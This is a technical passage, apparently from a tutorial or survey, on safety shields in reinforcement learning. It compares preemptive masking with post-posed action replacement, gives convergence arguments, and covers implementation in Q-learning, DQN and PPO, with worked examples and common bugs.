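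This shield is also preemptive, and its safety theorems cover only "compliant" policies, meaning those that always choose from the permitted probability distributions. In tests on three environments, including Pac-Man, robust shields met the required level of safety, while shields that used single estimates instead of intervals often missed it when there were few samples. Few samples could also make the intervals too wide to construct a robust shield at all. Each measurement used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, and even if all 45 episodes were safe, the true violation rate could still be about 6 percent. The support for these shields therefore comes mainly from the theorems.

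The theorems concern the probabilities with which the agent acts, so an ordinary post-posed check, which receives only the chosen action, cannot enforce their guarantees. If the limit for a risky action is 12 percent and the agent takes it half the time, each single choice still looks acceptable. The post-posed shields of Heck and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the agent's whole probability distribution before an action is drawn from it. To put such a shield behind an agent that outputs only a chosen action, a builder has to change the agent's interface, which a post-posed shield normally doesn't require.

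## The learning problem each placement creates

A learning agent works out what its actions do from the states and rewards that follow them. A shield also affects those states and rewards, so the agent learns in a different Markov decision process from the original. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the process, while a post-posed shield keeps all actions but gives each unsafe one the outcomes of its replacement.

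### Two processes from one

In both new processes, a state is a pair $(s, g)$ of the environment's state $s$ and the shield's game state $g$. The shield reads the observation $f(s)$ from $s$, and $r(s, a)$ is the expected reward. As before, $P(s, a, s')$ is the environment's transition probability.

Under a preemptive shield, the agent in $(s, g)$ can choose only from the list $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, f(s))$. The actions on the list work as they did before:

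$$P_{\text{pre}}\big((s,g), a, (s',g')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s, a, s') & \text{if } g' = \delta(g, f(s), a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward remains $r(s, a)$. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this process as the product of the environment and the shield, with unsafe actions removed.

Under a post-posed shield, the agent can choose any action in any state. Let $\rho(b \mid s, g, a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$. If $a$ is allowed, the shield executes $a$ itself with probability 1. If $a$ is unsafe, $\rho$ gives positive probability only to allowed actions. The process is then

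$$P_{\text{post}}\big((s,g), a, (s',g')\big) = \sum_{b} \rho(b \mid s, g, a)\, P_{\text{pre}}\big((s,g), b, (s',g')\big)$$

$$r_{\text{post}}(s, g, a) = \sum_{b} \rho(b \mid s, g, a)\, r(s, b)$$

A shield with one fixed replacement puts all the probability on a single $b$. Krasowski and colleagues give equivalent formulas for rules that pick the replacement from the state alone. Under such a rule, all unsafe actions in a state have the same outcomes.

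When the water tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed and free to change, the preemptive process has one action, "close", while the post-posed process has two, "open" and "close", which have the same effect.

### The best return is the same

Let $Q(s, g, b)$ be the return the agent can expect if $b$ is the executed action and it acts optimally afterwards. Proposing an unsafe action amounts to drawing at random from the allowed ones, and such a draw cannot be worth more on average than the best of them:

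$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_b \rho(b \mid s, g, a)\, Q(s, g, b) = \max_{b \in \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, f(s))} Q(s, g, b)$$

The left side is the best the agent can do in the post-posed process, and the right side is the best it can do in the preemptive one. Since the two sides are equal in every state, the optimal returns are equal.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that when replacement actions are drawn uniformly at random from the allowed actions, an optimal policy corresponds to the best safe policy in the original environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies projection in continuous action spaces. It proves that the optimal value functions are the same whether the safeguard is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. It adds that this theorem offers limited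 practical guidance, because learning algorithms rarely find optimal policies in continuous spaces.

A small example shows what can differ before the agent reaches the optimum. Each episode lasts one step, and the agent has three actions:

- $a$ is safe and earns a reward of −1.
- $b$ is safe and earns a reward of −2.
- $c$ is unsafe. A preemptive shield removes it, and a post-posed shield replaces it with $b$.

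An untrained agent might choose uniformly among the actions available to it.

| | Preemptive | Post-posed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can choose | $a$, $b$ | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
| Best return | −1 | −1 |
| Share of $a$ and $b$ executed under a uniform policy | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Average return under a uniform policy | −1.50 | −1.67 |

Both agents should learn to choose $a$, but the post-posed agent executes it less often at first. The gap grows with the number of unsafe actions. With ten unsafe actions, all replaced by $b$, a uniform policy would execute $a$ in one of 12 episodes on average under the post-posed shield, but still in half of them under the preemptive shield.

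The replacement rule causes this handicap, and a different rule can turn it into an advantage. If the shield replaced $c$ with $a$, the uniform policy would execute $a$ two thirds of the time and earn −1.33 on average, which is more than it earns under the preemptive shield. Proposing $c$ would then also be optimal, so a fully trained agent might keep proposing an unsafe action.

### Why learning still converges

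Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield preserves an algorithm's convergence guarantee. The product of shield and environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one. The argument works for both placements and does not depend on how the algorithm learns.

The learning algorithm's own requirements also still apply. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return for every pair of state and action, and its convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every pair. When a neural network supplies the estimates, there is often no convergence theorem, and adding a shield does not provide one.

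Alshiekh and colleagues require the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For post-posed shields, they also require the probabilities $\rho$ to stay the same throughout training. These may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's proposal, but not on how long the agent has been learning. If a builder switches the replacement for $c$ from $b$ to $a$ halfway through training, the return of $c$ jumps from −2 to −1, and what the agent has already learned about $c$ is wrong.

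The argument about post-posed shields also assumes that the agent learns about the action it proposed, because the process defines outcomes for proposed actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning updated on executed actions instead targets the optimal policy for an environment where the agent's actions are never modified.

### What the agent has to observe

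The tank's three-second rule shows why the shield's state matters. Suppose the agent observes the water level and whether the valve is open, but not how much longer the valve must stay in that position. At 50 litres, with the valve open, the agent proposes "close" to a post-posed shield.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Executed action | Level one second later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close | 49 to 50 litres |
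| 1 or 2 | Open | 50 to 52 litres |

The agent's observation and proposal are the same in both rows, but what happens next depends on when the agent last switched the valve, which the observation does not show. The process the agent observes is therefore not Markov, meaning the current observation and action do not determine the probabilities of what comes next.

The agent averages over the two cases, and the average it is trying to estimate changes with its own policy. If the flows average the middle of their ranges, the level rises by 1 litre per second while the valve is open and falls by 0.5 while it is closed. An agent that seldom switches the valve might find the rule in force on 20 percent of its visits to this situation, so proposing "close" lowers the level by 0.2 litres on average. If it starts switching more often and the share reaches 60 percent, the same proposal raises the level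 by 0.4 litres on average.

The problem remains with a preemptive shield. At 50 litres, its list of allowed actions shows whether the valve is free to change, but if the list contains only "open", the valve could have to stay open for one more second or for two. The agent can close the valve a second earlier in the first case, so the two situations can have different returns.

Adding the missing information to the observation solves this problem. In the tank, an agent that already observes the level also needs only the valve's position and the remaining seconds, which together have six combinations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues design shields that limit the risk of a whole run, so the agent needs to observe the remaining risk budget. They define the shield as a new decision process with the budget in its state, and prove that this process has an optimal policy that needs no memory and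 no randomness. Each action in the new process is a choice of probabilities, so the policy may still act randomly in the original environment.

The shield's state can be left out when the agent's observation already determines it. In a common case identified by Alshiekh and colleagues, the specification only restricts each moment separately and the abstraction's state follows from the latest observation, so the shield needs no memory of its own. The tank without the three-second rule is such a case, because opening the valve is then allowed up to 97 litres and closing it from 2 litres upwards, whatever the agent did before. Designers can also meet the condition by including the time since the last switch in the environment's state from the start.

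This requirement seems to conflict with another statement by Alshiekh and colleagues, that under post-posed shielding the learning algorithm observes only the environment's state and need not know that it is shielded. They write this while discussing agents that have finished learning and follow a fixed policy, and it is correct for those agents because they have no learning left to disturb. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) similarly treats shields as wrappers around the environment that protect any agent, whether or not it can learn.

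During training, the same statement holds for safety but not for convergence. An agent that cannot observe the valve's timer will never overflow the tank, but it may converge to a poor policy or fail to converge. A wrapper can largely solve this problem by adding the shield's state to the observation it passes on. The agent's algorithm then treats the timer as another part of the environment and needs no special code for the shield. An agent trained without that input would have to be retrained to use it.

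### Shields that change during training

The convergence argument assumes a fixed shield, but some designs improve the shield while the agent learns. Waga and colleagues start without a model and infer one from the runs observed so far. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), the system updates its estimates of the environment's behaviour as it runs and periodically computes a new shield from them.

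Every such change gives the agent a new decision process. If the changes eventually stop, the argument applies from then on, because an algorithm that converges from any starting estimates also converges from outdated ones. Correcting outdated estimates may take a long time, however, if the agent has nearly stopped exploring or adjusts its estimates only in tiny steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports temporary drops in performance after shield updates in three of its test environments. Such drops would be expected while an agent adapts to new rules, but they do not prove that this is the cause.

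If the changes never stop, a builder could try to preserve the argument by treating everything the shield has learned as part of its state. The combined process would again be Markov, but a shield that keeps accumulating data never returns to an earlier state, and Q-learning needs to revisit states. The idea works better if the shield's knowledge resets each episode, because the same stages of knowledge then recur. The training setup in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* suits this approach because each episode may take place in a different environment, and the agent has to learn how to gather information about it.

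Updating the shield also affects the stored learning tuples that many algorithms reuse. Under a preemptive shield, a tuple still correctly describes what its action did to the environment, even if the action is no longer on the list. But under a post-posed shield, a tuple that links the proposal $c$ to a reward of −2 becomes false once the shield allows $c$ or replaces it with $a$. The builder should therefore discard or relabel tuples whose proposals the new shield treats differently.

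### When the two placements act identically

Preemptive and post-posed shields can produce the same behaviour even while the agent still favours unsafe actions, if the post-posed shield uses the agent's preferences to choose the replacement action.

One way is to reject an unsafe proposal and ask the agent to draw again from its policy until it draws an allowed action. Let $\pi(b)$ be the probability of an allowed action $b$ and $u$ the total probability of all unsafe actions. The shield executes $b$ if the agent draws it at once, or after one rejected draw, or after two, and so on:

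$$\pi(b) + u\,\pi(b) + u^2\,\pi(b) + \dots = \frac{\pi(b)}{1 - u}$$

A mask that rescales the remaining probabilities, as in the frozen-stream example, gives the same result. In the three-action example, suppose a partly trained policy chooses $a$ with probability 0.6, $b$ with 0.1 and $c$ with 0.3.

| Shield | Executes $a$ | Executes $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with rescaled probabilities | 0.86 | 0.14 |
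| Draw again until the action is allowed | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Replace $c$ with a uniformly random allowed action | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replace $c$ with $b$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Uniform replacement gives both allowed actions the same extra probability, which makes the agent's behaviour more random. Drawing again until an action is allowed keeps their ratio at six to one, but takes $1/(1-u)$ draws on average, where $u$ is the probability the policy gives to unsafe actions. If $u$ is 0.99, that is 100 draws. If $u$ is 1, the loop never ends and the shield needs another rule, so Heck and colleagues then choose uniformly among the allowed actions.

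Drawing again breaks the condition that $\rho$ stay fixed during training, because the replacement for $c$ is drawn from the agent's policy, which changes as it learns. The convergence argument can still apply if the builder treats the accepted draw as the agent's choice and leaves rejected draws out of the learning tuples. The agent then learns in the preemptive process. The algorithm must also work with the rescaled probabilities, 0.86 instead of 0.6 for $a$. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* says that rescaling may interfere with training because the executed actions no longer come from the distribution the agent learned.

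If an agent ranks all its actions by estimated return, the ranking variant of the post-posed shield executes the action that a greedy masked agent with the same estimates would choose, as long as both break ties in the same way. Suppose the agent has never tried $c$, so its estimate for $c$ is still the initial 0, while its estimates for $a$ and $b$ are correct. It ranks the actions $c, a, b$, and the shield blocks $c$ and executes $a$. If the agent sent only its top choice, the shield would replace $c$ with $b$.

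The ranking has to cover exploration as well. A masked agent exploring at random picks uniformly from the allowed actions. A post-posed agent does the same if it sends all its actions in random order, because each allowed action is equally likely to be the first allowed one in the list. If it sends a single random action instead, it explores with the uneven shares of one third and two thirds from the earlier table.

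## Making a learning algorithm choose from a filtered list

Under a preemptive shield, the agent's set of actions varies from state to state, but most learning code assumes a fixed set. A neural network, for example, has one output for every action in $A$, including those the shield forbids. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026 theory paper) notes that the classical theory fixes the set only for convenience, and that letting it vary does little more than make the notation burdensome. In code, the builder has to find every place where the algorithm picks an action, or takes a maximum or a sum over actions, and restrict it to the allowed ones.

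*Confessions of a Masked MDP* argues against learning methods that treat permissibility and reward as one signal, because permissibility is deterministic and reward is noisy. Penalising forbidden actions combines the two in this way. It would take less work than changing the algorithm, but the agent would have to estimate from samples which actions are forbidden, even though the shield already provides this information.

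Let $L(s)$ be the list of allowed actions in state $s$, where $s$ includes the shield's state if the list depends on it.

### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the return towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. The target is called bootstrapped because it relies on the algorithm's own estimates. A deep Q-network (DQN) works the same way with a neural network in place of the table. Krasowski and colleagues describe three changes that masking requires in a DQN:

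1. When the agent explores, it draws uniformly from $L(s)$.
2. When it exploits what it knows, it picks the action in $L(s)$ with the highest estimate.
3. The target takes its maximum over the actions allowed in the next state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in L(s')} Q(s', a')$$

The first two changes are enough to keep the agent's choices on the list. Omitting the third makes the estimates wrong but causes no violation, so a builder can easily miss the mistake.

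Adding an earlier decision to the three-action example shows the damage. The agent can stop immediately for a reward of −1.5, or receive a reward of −1 and enter the state with actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its estimates for $a$ and $b$ are correct, at −1 and −2. The shield excludes $c$, so the agent has never tried it, and the estimate for $c$ is still the initial 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Maximum taken over | Best estimate in the next state | Target for entering | Agent's choice | Return it earns |
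|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0, from $c$ | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.0 | Enter | −1.9 |
| Allowed actions | −1, from $a$ | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 | Stop | −1.5 |

More training doesn't correct the error, because the agent never executes $c$ and so never updates the estimate for $c$. If no reward is positive and every state has an untried action like $c$, the unrestricted maximum is always 0. Every target then equals the immediate reward, so the agent learns to ignore future rewards.

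With positive rewards, the same bug can stay hidden. If $a$ earned +1, the maximum would be $a$'s value with or without the restriction, and the error would appear only when somebody added a penalty for each time step. Positive rewards protect a DQN less, because updates for other actions change the network's shared weights, so its estimate for $c$ can drift to any value, including a high one.

If the Q-values are in a table and the shield never changes, the builder can set the excluded entries to minus infinity at the start, since nothing will update them. In a DQN, the target needs an explicit mask. The algorithm stores learning tuples and computes their targets much later, so it must either store the list for $s'$ with each tuple or be able to recompute it. If the shield has changed in the meantime, the target should use the new list, because those are the actions the agent will have when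 it reaches $s'$ again. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, needs no mask in its target because it builds the target from the action the agent takes next, which is already on the list.

Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, applies all three restrictions to a simulated hypersonic vehicle. The agent chooses among 20 combinations of angle of attack and throttle, between 1 and 20 of which are allowed, depending on the state. Rastgoftar calls the restricted target a "mask-consistent" backup and gives the reason above, that an unrestricted target would spread optimistic values through infeasible actions. Near the desired cruise condition, the reward consists only of penalties, as in the worst case of the example, so an estimate left at 0 would be at least as high as any accurate one. The case for the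 restriction rests on this reasoning, because the paper does not compare the two targets in simulation.

To keep the flight smooth, the agent normally picks from the allowed actions closest to its previous command, but the learning target covers the whole list. Rastgoftar argues that the estimates then reflect everything that is feasible. However, the estimated value of the next state can then depend on an action that the smoothing rule excludes, which is a milder form of the same inflation. The shield also tests each action at only one representative point per cell of a discretised state space. An action that is safe at that point may be unsafe elsewhere in the cell, so the abstraction is not conservative enough to guarantee safety.

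### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The network outputs a score $l_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Masking restricts the softmax to the list:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_{b \in L(s)} e^{l_b}} & \text{if } a \in L(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

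This is the same rescaling as in the frozen-stream example. Programs usually get the same result by replacing each excluded logit with a large negative number $M$, such as $-10^8$, and applying the ordinary softmax. The exponential of $-10^8$ is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The size of $M$ matters for safety. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses −20 in one part of its method to keep a calculation finite. If a shield used that value, and the allowed actions $a$ and $b$ had logits of 0, the agent would choose the forbidden action $c$ about once in a billion steps. Over a billion steps of training, the chance of choosing it at least once would be 64 percent. That chance would rise if the allowed logits fell.

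Systems that play StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masks before anyone had analysed them. The full action set in Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, most of them invalid at any given moment. Huang and Ontañón (2020) provided the analysis in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They found that earlier work described the technique in a few sentences without justifying it, and they asked whether the policy gradient theorem, which the algorithm uses to update its parameters, still applies when an outside process alters the probabilities.

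The proof starts from the fact that, in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant $M$. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'$ is differentiable in the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The gradient computed from $\pi'$ is therefore the correct policy gradient for $\pi'$. The excluded logits receive no gradient because the derivative of a constant is zero.

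In the three-action example with equal logits, the masked policy chooses $a$ and $b$ with probability 1/2 each. For each draw, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by the reward:

| Action drawn | Gradient of $\log \pi'$ for ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | −1 | (−1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| $b$ | (−1/2, 1/2, 0) | −2 | (1, −1, 0) |
| Average | | | (1/4, −1/4, 0) |

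The update raises the logit of $a$, lowers that of $b$ and leaves $c$ alone.

Huang and Ontañón also study a faulty version they call naive masking, which draws actions from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one. The average in the example then becomes (0, −1/2, 1/2), so the update raises the logit of $c$, an action the agent has never executed.

Most implementations first subtract an estimate of the state's value from the reward, and the naive gradient depends on that estimate. With the correct value of −1.5, the gradient is (1/4, −1/4, 0), the same as with proper masking. With an estimate of −2, it is (1/3, −1/6, −1/6), which lowers the logit of $c$ instead. Errors in the value estimate cancel out on average under proper masking, but the naive version turns them into arbitrary changes to the excluded logits.

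This may help explain why naive masking did not fail outright in the experiments. Agents had to harvest resources in a small strategy game, μRTS, on maps of four sizes. The table gives the mean final return over four runs and, in brackets, the share of training needed before the average return passed 40, if it did. The penalty method lets agents choose invalid actions and punishes them for it, and the table shows its results for the best of four penalty sizes.

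| Map | Masking | Naive masking | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 (9%) | 59.6 (12%) | 40.0 (14%) |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (14%) | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (31%) | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 (18%) | 38.5 (49%) | 0.5 |

On the smallest map, the naive agents even learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But they needed far more training than properly masked agents on the two largest maps, and their policies changed much more sharply from one update to the next. The penalty results support the objection to mixing permissibility with reward, since penalized agents hardly ever found a reward except on the smallest map. Even the masked agents could choose some invalid commands, because the mask covered only which unit to command and which to attack. Invalid commands were also useless rather than dangerous, so the experiment provides evidence about learning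 speed but not about safety.

### Why PPO needs the old list

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in those experiments, collects a batch of steps with its current policy and then goes over the batch several times. On each pass, it compares the probability that the updated policy gives to an action with the probability the action had when the agent took it:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi'_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

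PPO clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has moved an action's probability far enough in the desired direction, that step stops contributing to the gradient. Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so every ratio should be 1. In the three-action example, $a$ has a probability of 1/2 with the mask and 1/3 without it, so applying the mask to only one of the policies makes the ratio for $a$ either 2/3 or 3/2.

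| Mask applied to | First ratio for $a$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities | 1 | Correct |
| Old only | 0.67 | Steps that went worse than expected contribute nothing |
| New only | 1.5 | Steps that went better than expected contribute nothing |
| Neither | 1 | Naive masking |

PPO recomputes the probability of the chosen action on every pass, after the agent has left the state, so the program has to store the list of allowed actions with each step. Querying the shield again is risky because it may return a different list if it has memory or has changed since. If the new list lacks the action the agent took, that action's new probability would be zero. PPO needs the old list to reconstruct a past choice, but a DQN target estimates future returns and should use the current list.

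This matters in practice when the mask is learned. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to infer which actions are allowed from raw input, such as the image of a Sudoku grid. They write PPO's objective in terms of the masked policy. Because the network keeps learning, the list of allowed actions it produces for the same image can change during training. Such a mask reduces violations but does not rule them out, so it is not a shield in the strict sense.

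PPO usually adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and the program should compute this entropy from the masked policy too. The part of PPO that estimates a state's value needs no mask, because it outputs one number per state rather than one per action.

### A workflow with current tools

Builders no longer have to write all this themselves. Pranger and Könighofer designed TempestPy, published in June 2026, to plug into Gymnasium, the common Python interface between agents and environments. They combine it with MaskablePPO, a ready-made version of PPO that accepts masks. For the grid worlds that come with the library, the workflow has three steps:

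1. A call to `write_prism()` generates a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models.
2. A `ShieldFactory` computes the risk of every action in every state, once, before training. The user supplies the safety property and the risk threshold.
3. A `PreShieldWrapper` around the environment gives MaskablePPO a list of true and false values at each step, one for each action.

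For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that translates each observation into one of the model's states. The wrapper looks up the list from the current observation alone, so a rule with memory, like the water tank's three-second rule, works only if the observation includes the timer. The library also has to enumerate the model's states, which limits it to small state spaces.

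Pranger and Könighofer tested the workflow on two grids, averaging five runs for each setting. On the first grid, which had slippery tiles beside lava, the shielded agents reached a high reward early in training. The unshielded agent also ended with a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training, so its reward alone would have been a misleading measure of its safety.

On the second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. The shield allowed no risk and was designed as if the opponent might do anything, although the opponent followed a fixed route. Despite that caution, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to evade the opponent and its reward stayed low. These conditions favour a shield, because the library derives the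 model from the environment's own definition, so the two match. The shielded agent was compared with ordinary PPO, so the experiment does not show whether a post-posed shield would have done as well.

The documentation of Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, the package that contains MaskablePPO, lists several restrictions on the algorithm. It does not support continuous actions or recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step, so an agent cannot make up for a missing timer by remembering when it last switched the valve. Users who run environments in parallel processes with Stable-Baselines3's `SubprocVecEnv` must build the mask function into the environment, because the separate `ActionMasker` wrapper does not work there.

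### What the agent never learns

The zero in the gradient (1/4, −1/4, 0) means that the agent learns nothing about $c$. Even after a million episodes, it has no evidence whether $c$ would have earned −2 or +100, or caused an accident. A builder therefore cannot use the agent's estimates to work out how much reward the shield gives up. If a later version of the shield allows $c$, the agent starts from whatever value $c$ happens to have.

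When an action is allowed in some states and excluded in others, a masked agent learns the action's value but not which states allow it. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which "descend" works only on a staircase. Under masking, the network's internal activity in states where the action was valid stayed correlated with its activity in states where it was not, at between about 0.8 and 1 throughout training, so the network hardly distinguished the two. This matters only if someone removes the mask.

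Training the same network to predict which actions are valid was meant to supply the missing information, and it lowered the correlation to about 0.4. With the true masks still in place, the average return in Craftax rose from 45.6 to 48.8 for the largest of three network designs but fell from 30.4 to 28.7 and from 38.3 to 38.1 for the other two, so the gain in return is uncertain. The predictor was about 99 percent accurate, which makes it useful for diagnosis, but it can't replace a shield.

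The absence of a gradient also has a benefit. An unmasked agent in Craftax tries "descend" in corridors, where it is useless, and learns to choose it less often. Because the network shares its weights across states, the action also becomes less likely on staircases before the agent has reached one. Its probability there dropped from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, whereas masked agents chose it on staircases about half the time or more. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that an entropy bonus does not prevent the drop because it has no direct effect in states the agent has not visited. The unmasked agents eventually made up most of the difference, finishing at 43.9 with the largest network, against 45.6 with masks. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a simpler game where the rare action is opening a door, unmasked agents with the largest network needed 84 percent of the training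 frames to reach a return of 1, compared with 63 percent for masked agents.

### Implementation errors and their symptoms

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Exploration draws from all actions | Violations in proportion to the exploration rate. At a rate of 10 percent, with one of three actions excluded, the agent executes it in about 3 percent of steps. |
| The Q-learning target covers all actions | No violations, but estimates stay above the returns the agent earns. |
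| The code multiplies scores by 0 instead of replacing them with $M$ | The agent still chooses excluded actions. With three logits of 1, $c$ keeps a probability of 16 percent. A Q-learning agent prefers $c$ whenever all allowed estimates are negative. |
| The gradient comes from the unmasked policy | Large changes in the policy between updates, and slow learning on larger problems. |
| Only one of PPO's two probabilities uses the mask | Ratios differ from 1 before the first update. |
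| The program stores a list with the wrong time step | Some stored actions are missing from their own list, and the loss jumps. |
| The masked logit is minus infinity | The entropy becomes "not a number", because the program multiplies zero by infinity. Low-precision arithmetic can cause this even with $M = -10^8$, since 16-bit numbers may reach only about 65,500. |
| Evaluation runs without the mask | Good results in training, and poor or unsafe ones in evaluation. MaskablePPO needs its own evaluation functions for this reason. |
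| The list is empty | No error message. All logits equal $M$, so the softmax gives every action the same probability, and the agent picks a forbidden one at random. |

In *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, an undated forum thread about the software library RLlib, a user reports that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two policies differ, became infinite during masked training. The thread does not establish the cause. One possible cause is comparing an unmasked old policy with a masked new one, since $c$ then has a probability of 1/3 in the first and zero in the second, which makes the divergence infinite.

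Two automatic checks catch several of these errors early. The program can verify that every stored action is on the list stored with it, and that all PPO ratios equal 1, up to rounding, on the first pass over a new batch. Neither check detects naive masking, but the builder can detect it by checking whether the gradient for a single state is zero for every excluded logit.

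## What to tell the agent when its action is overwritten

A post-posed shield needs no mask in the learning code, but the builder has to choose which allowed action to execute in place of an unsafe one, since the definition of $\lambda_{\text{post}}$ allows any of them. The builder also has to choose which action to store with the reward in the learning tuple, the record of state, action, reward and next state from which the agent updates. Neither choice affects safety, but a poor one can leave the agent proposing the same unsafe action forever and earning the worst safe reward each time.

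### Choosing the replacement

| Replacement | What the shield has to compute | What the agent experiences |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed action per state | Nothing new, since the table exists in advance | The fixed action, far more often than the others |
| A random allowed action | The full list of allowed actions | All allowed actions, with equal extra probability |
| The output of a failsafe controller | One safe action | The failsafe action, far more often than the others |
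| The next action in the agent's ranking | One safety check per ranked action, until one passes | The actions it already prefers |
| The best action in a simulation | Many simulated steps | The actions with the highest predicted return |

Krasowski and colleagues point out that a failsafe controller has to supply only one safe action, so the computation it requires need not grow with the number of actions. Sampling from the full list of safe actions takes as much computation as computing a mask. If the shield cannot finish the list within a time step, the failsafe controller is the only workable option.

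There is little evidence on whether failsafe or random replacement earns more reward. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which Ceusters and co-authors did better with failsafe replacement. Krasowski and colleagues' own experience with a pendulum and a quadrotor suggests that random replacement might do better, and they consider a failsafe controller unnecessary where safe actions are easy to sample, as in discrete problems. They list the effect of the replacement rule on learning as an open question.

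A shield that interferes as little as possible can also keep the system close to danger. Suppose an agent controlling the water tank's valve always proposes "open". The shield closes the valve only when it must, and lets the agent open it again as soon as the level is down to 93 litres. The valve then keeps opening and closing as the level swings between about 93 and 99 litres. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of oscillation at the edge of the safe set, and a related problem in which the replacement action holds a robot in place, so the robot never finishes its task.

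### Replacement by prediction

That paper's remedy is a shield that chooses the replacement action by simulating what happens next. The method builds on Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate extra training steps.

1. It checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe up to a prediction horizon $N$. If so, the agent's action goes through.
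2. If not, the shield copies the agent's estimates for all states within reach and improves the copy with simulated steps. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, the simulation executes the fallback action instead, so the copy takes future interventions into account.
3. The shield picks the best action according to the copy, or occasionally a random one to escape from loops. It checks this action for safety before executing it.
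4. At the next intervention, the shield makes a new copy from the agent's original estimates. A temporary obstacle therefore leaves no lasting mark on them.

The tests used small grids that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the agent's learned route. The agent stood still forever under a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", and it went round in a loop under the predictive shield with $N = 0$. With $N = 1$ the agent reached the goal in 6 percent more steps than the shortest path, and with $N = 2$ in 5 percent more, but the longer horizon raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

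In the other grid, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. "Stop" was the best replacement because the agent just waited for the gate to open. Agents with predictive shields took 5 to 7 percent more steps than necessary. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would have been better.

This shield does not keep interference minimal, because it may override an action that is safe now if the policy would lead to danger later. It was tested on an agent that had finished training. During training, it would also break the condition that replacement probabilities stay fixed, because the replacements depend on a model and on estimates that keep changing.

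### Rankings and several updates per step

A ranking avoids the computation that simulation requires by using preferences the agent already has, and it lets the agent learn more from each step. We can add two more unsafe actions, $d$ and $e$, to the three-action example, in which $a$ earns −1 and $b$ earns −2. If the agent sends the ranking $c, d, a$, the shield rejects $c$ and $d$ and executes $a$. The agent can then update its estimates for all three actions from a single reward. If it sends $c, d, e$, the shield rejects all three and executes $b$, which allows four updates. In general, Alshiekh and colleagues count up to one more update than the ranking has actions.

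One of the paper's two ways of scoring rejected actions is to give them the reward that the executed action earned. The score for a rejected action $c$ then depends on the rest of the ranking, and is −1 if $a$ comes next but −2 if $b$ does. The paper's convergence argument handles this by treating the whole ranking as one action. But 20 actions have 6,840 possible rankings of three, and a program that stores one estimate per action instead is not running ordinary Q-learning on those rankings, so the convergence theorem does not directly cover it.

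The other way is to give each rejected action a fixed punishment instead of the reward. The only stated requirement is that the punishment be negative, which is not enough when ordinary rewards are negative too. With a punishment of −0.5, $c$ looks better than $a$. If the agent sends only its top choice to the shield, and the shield replaces $c$ with $b$, the agent would then propose $c$ forever and earn −2 each time. Subtracting a penalty from the reward actually received avoids this, because $c$ then always scores below the action that replaced it.

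### Four ways to record an intervention

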